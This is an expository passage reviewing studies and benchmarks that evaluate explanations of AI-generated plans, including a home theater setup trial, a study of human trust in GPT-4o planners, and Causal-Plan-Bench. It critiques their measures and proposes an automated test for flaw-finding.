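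Questions about new situations are harder to answer without understanding the plan. A study can add an action that lets the ladder dry, then ask whether the ladder could now be painted first. Readers who know that the wet ladder was the obstacle will say yes, while those who think the problem was drips will probably say no. The study can also remove the goal of painting the ceiling and ask whether the trip for paint is still necessary. A reader whose explanation mentioned only the ceiling may get this wrong. Either test needs a second group that sees the plan without the explanation, because many people could work out a three-action plan unaided.

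Ratings are much easier to collect than measures of performance. Krarup and colleagues' warehouse study relied on satisfaction ratings, whereas Eifler's measured how many points people earned. The two kinds of measure can disagree, as they did in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) evaluate performance, understanding and trust for explanations that include the goals of the system's designer.

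*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) is a more typical example. It studies a program that chooses the tone, detail and format of a language model's explanations of plans. The 32 participants rated how well these suited them, requested a second version, and rated that too. They were asked whether the new version helped them understand the plan, but no question required them to use that understanding. Their descriptions of the text were also an unreliable guide to the style the program had chosen. Of the 19 people who received an explanation meant to be highly detailed, 12 described it as a summary.

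*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tests the gap between ratings and usefulness more directly, though for forecasts instead of plans. It takes explanations that had scored well for quality and tries them on five tasks. Their high quality did not reliably make them useful, and some were reassuring when the forecasting model had failed. Language models stood in for users, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

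### The home theater trial

Bercher and colleagues tested plan explanations in a randomized trial with 59 participants, who had to connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. An electronic assistant told them which cable to plug in where and showed photographs with the ports highlighted. Twenty-nine participants received only these instructions, and the other 30 also saw two explanations at fixed points. The longer one traced the video signal from the Blu-ray player through an adapter, a cable and the amplifier to the television.

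Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were that their setup would do what the task required. The average was 4.66 without explanations and 4.50 with them. Participants also rated the assistant slightly lower overall with explanations (25.8 out of 30) than without them (27.4). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial did not support the hypothesis that explanations increase confidence.

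Bercher and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to care about the explanations because they could turn the devices on to see whether everything worked. The explanations also appeared without anybody asking for them, which may have annoyed participants or made them suspect a trick. Some clicked past the explanations without reading them. Others wanted the explanation before the instruction instead of after it.

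These reasons are plausible, but a bigger problem is that the trial measured confidence. The control group averaged 4.66, which left hardly any room for improvement. More importantly, some people rated themselves "certain" even though they had forgotten to connect some of the cables. A good explanation should make them less certain, because it might help them notice that the signal has no route to the television. Even a significant fall in confidence could therefore have been a good result.

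Comparing the number of correct setups in each group would have been more informative. The researchers could also have asked which picture would disappear if someone unplugged a particular cable. That question has a right answer and would test whether participants understood the route of the signal.

### Trust in plans from a language model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, measured both people's trust and their performance on a task with right answers. They recruited 30 people online to judge plans for a two-gripper robot that moves balls between rooms. The plans from Fast Downward were always correct, while half of those from GPT-4o were wrong. Each participant judged two plans in each of four conditions and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting faulty ones.

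| Condition | Correct judgments, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o with a chance to have the plan revised | 1.38 |

Explanations significantly improved people's judgments of GPT-4o's plans but had no significant effect on trust, which depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average trust in Fast Downward rose from 5.68 to 6.27 once they learned how its plans had turned out, while trust in GPT-4o stayed just below 4.

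The improvement in judgments is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one included a verdict, for example that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4. Participants read this verdict before deciding whether to accept the plan, whereas in the plain GPT-4o condition they decided before learning whether the plan was correct. Even with the verdict, they misjudged about one in eight plans. A fairer experiment would describe what each action was for and leave participants to find any mistake.

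Fast Downward's high score also has a simple explanation. Someone who accepted every plan without reading it would score 2 out of 2 for a planner that is always right, but only 1 out of 2 for one that is right half the time.

The lack of an effect on trust is not necessarily a failure, because half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong and explanations that exposed the mistakes should not have made people trust it more. Chen and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people adjust their trust to the right level. They are more concerned about revisions. Average trust after the intervention was 4.45 when people could have a plan revised and 3.85 with plain GPT-4o, although their judgments were no better. Neither difference was significant, but the pattern is a reason not to use trust as the measure of success.

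### Can language models find the flaw in a plan?

Anyone who can explain a plan should be able to identify what is wrong with a faulty one. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the task of finding errors in plans in Causal-Plan-Bench, a set of 1,200 questions about first-person videos of activities such as cooking and factory work. The model receives a video of the first part of an activity and a flawed plan for the rest. It must identify the wrong step and the type of error, and write the corrected steps.

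Lu and colleagues tested 15 models. The table gives the overall scores, out of 100, and "robustness" scores of some of them. Robustness is a model's average score on three tasks: finding flaws, predicting what happens if a condition does not hold, and recovering from a failure.

| Model | Year | Overall | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Planner | 2026 | 45.28 | 45.17 |
| GPT-6-astra | 2026 | 43.04 | 44.17 |
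| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 38.18 | 38.90 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 2026 | 36.99 | 38.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 33.66 | 35.93 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 2025 | 33.23 | 33.13 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 32.58 | 32.07 |

Human experts scored 86.97 overall. The researchers built Causal Planner by training Qwen3-VL on a million similar questions. Newer general models are better at these tasks, as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-6-astra shows, but the best of them scored only about half as high as the experts.

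Causal Planner's one-point lead over GPT-6-astra for robustness is weak evidence that it is more robust. GPT-5.6-sol graded the open-ended answers, and it had also generated Causal Planner's training questions and graded its answers during training. Two other language models also ranked Causal Planner first among five models, but those five did not include GPT-6-astra. When three experts scored 900 of the answers, GPT-5.6-sol's scores followed theirs fairly closely but were about 3 points higher on average. GPT-5.6-sol sometimes misjudged whether a repair was complete, a central part of the flaw-finding task.

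The scores also depend heavily on visual information. Without the videos and other visual input, GPT-5.6-sol's overall score fell from 36.99 to 20.07. A model might therefore fail because it misread the video, even if it could have found the same flaw in a written plan. The benchmark is good evidence that current models struggle to diagnose plans for physical tasks from video, but much weaker evidence about a case like the painting problem, where the model would receive the full definition of every action.

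A test of how well a model explains faulty plans would be easy to build and would not need a language model as a judge. A program could create the faulty plans by swapping or deleting actions in valid ones and keeping the versions that fail. For GetPaint, PaintLadder, PaintCeiling, it should accept either painting job as the misplaced step, since moving either one fixes the plan. It could check the model's repair by running it, and count the changes to see whether the repair was as small as possible. It could also check the model's reason for the failure by changing the fact the model cites. If the model cites the wet ladder, the faulty plan should work once painting the ladder no longer makes it wet.
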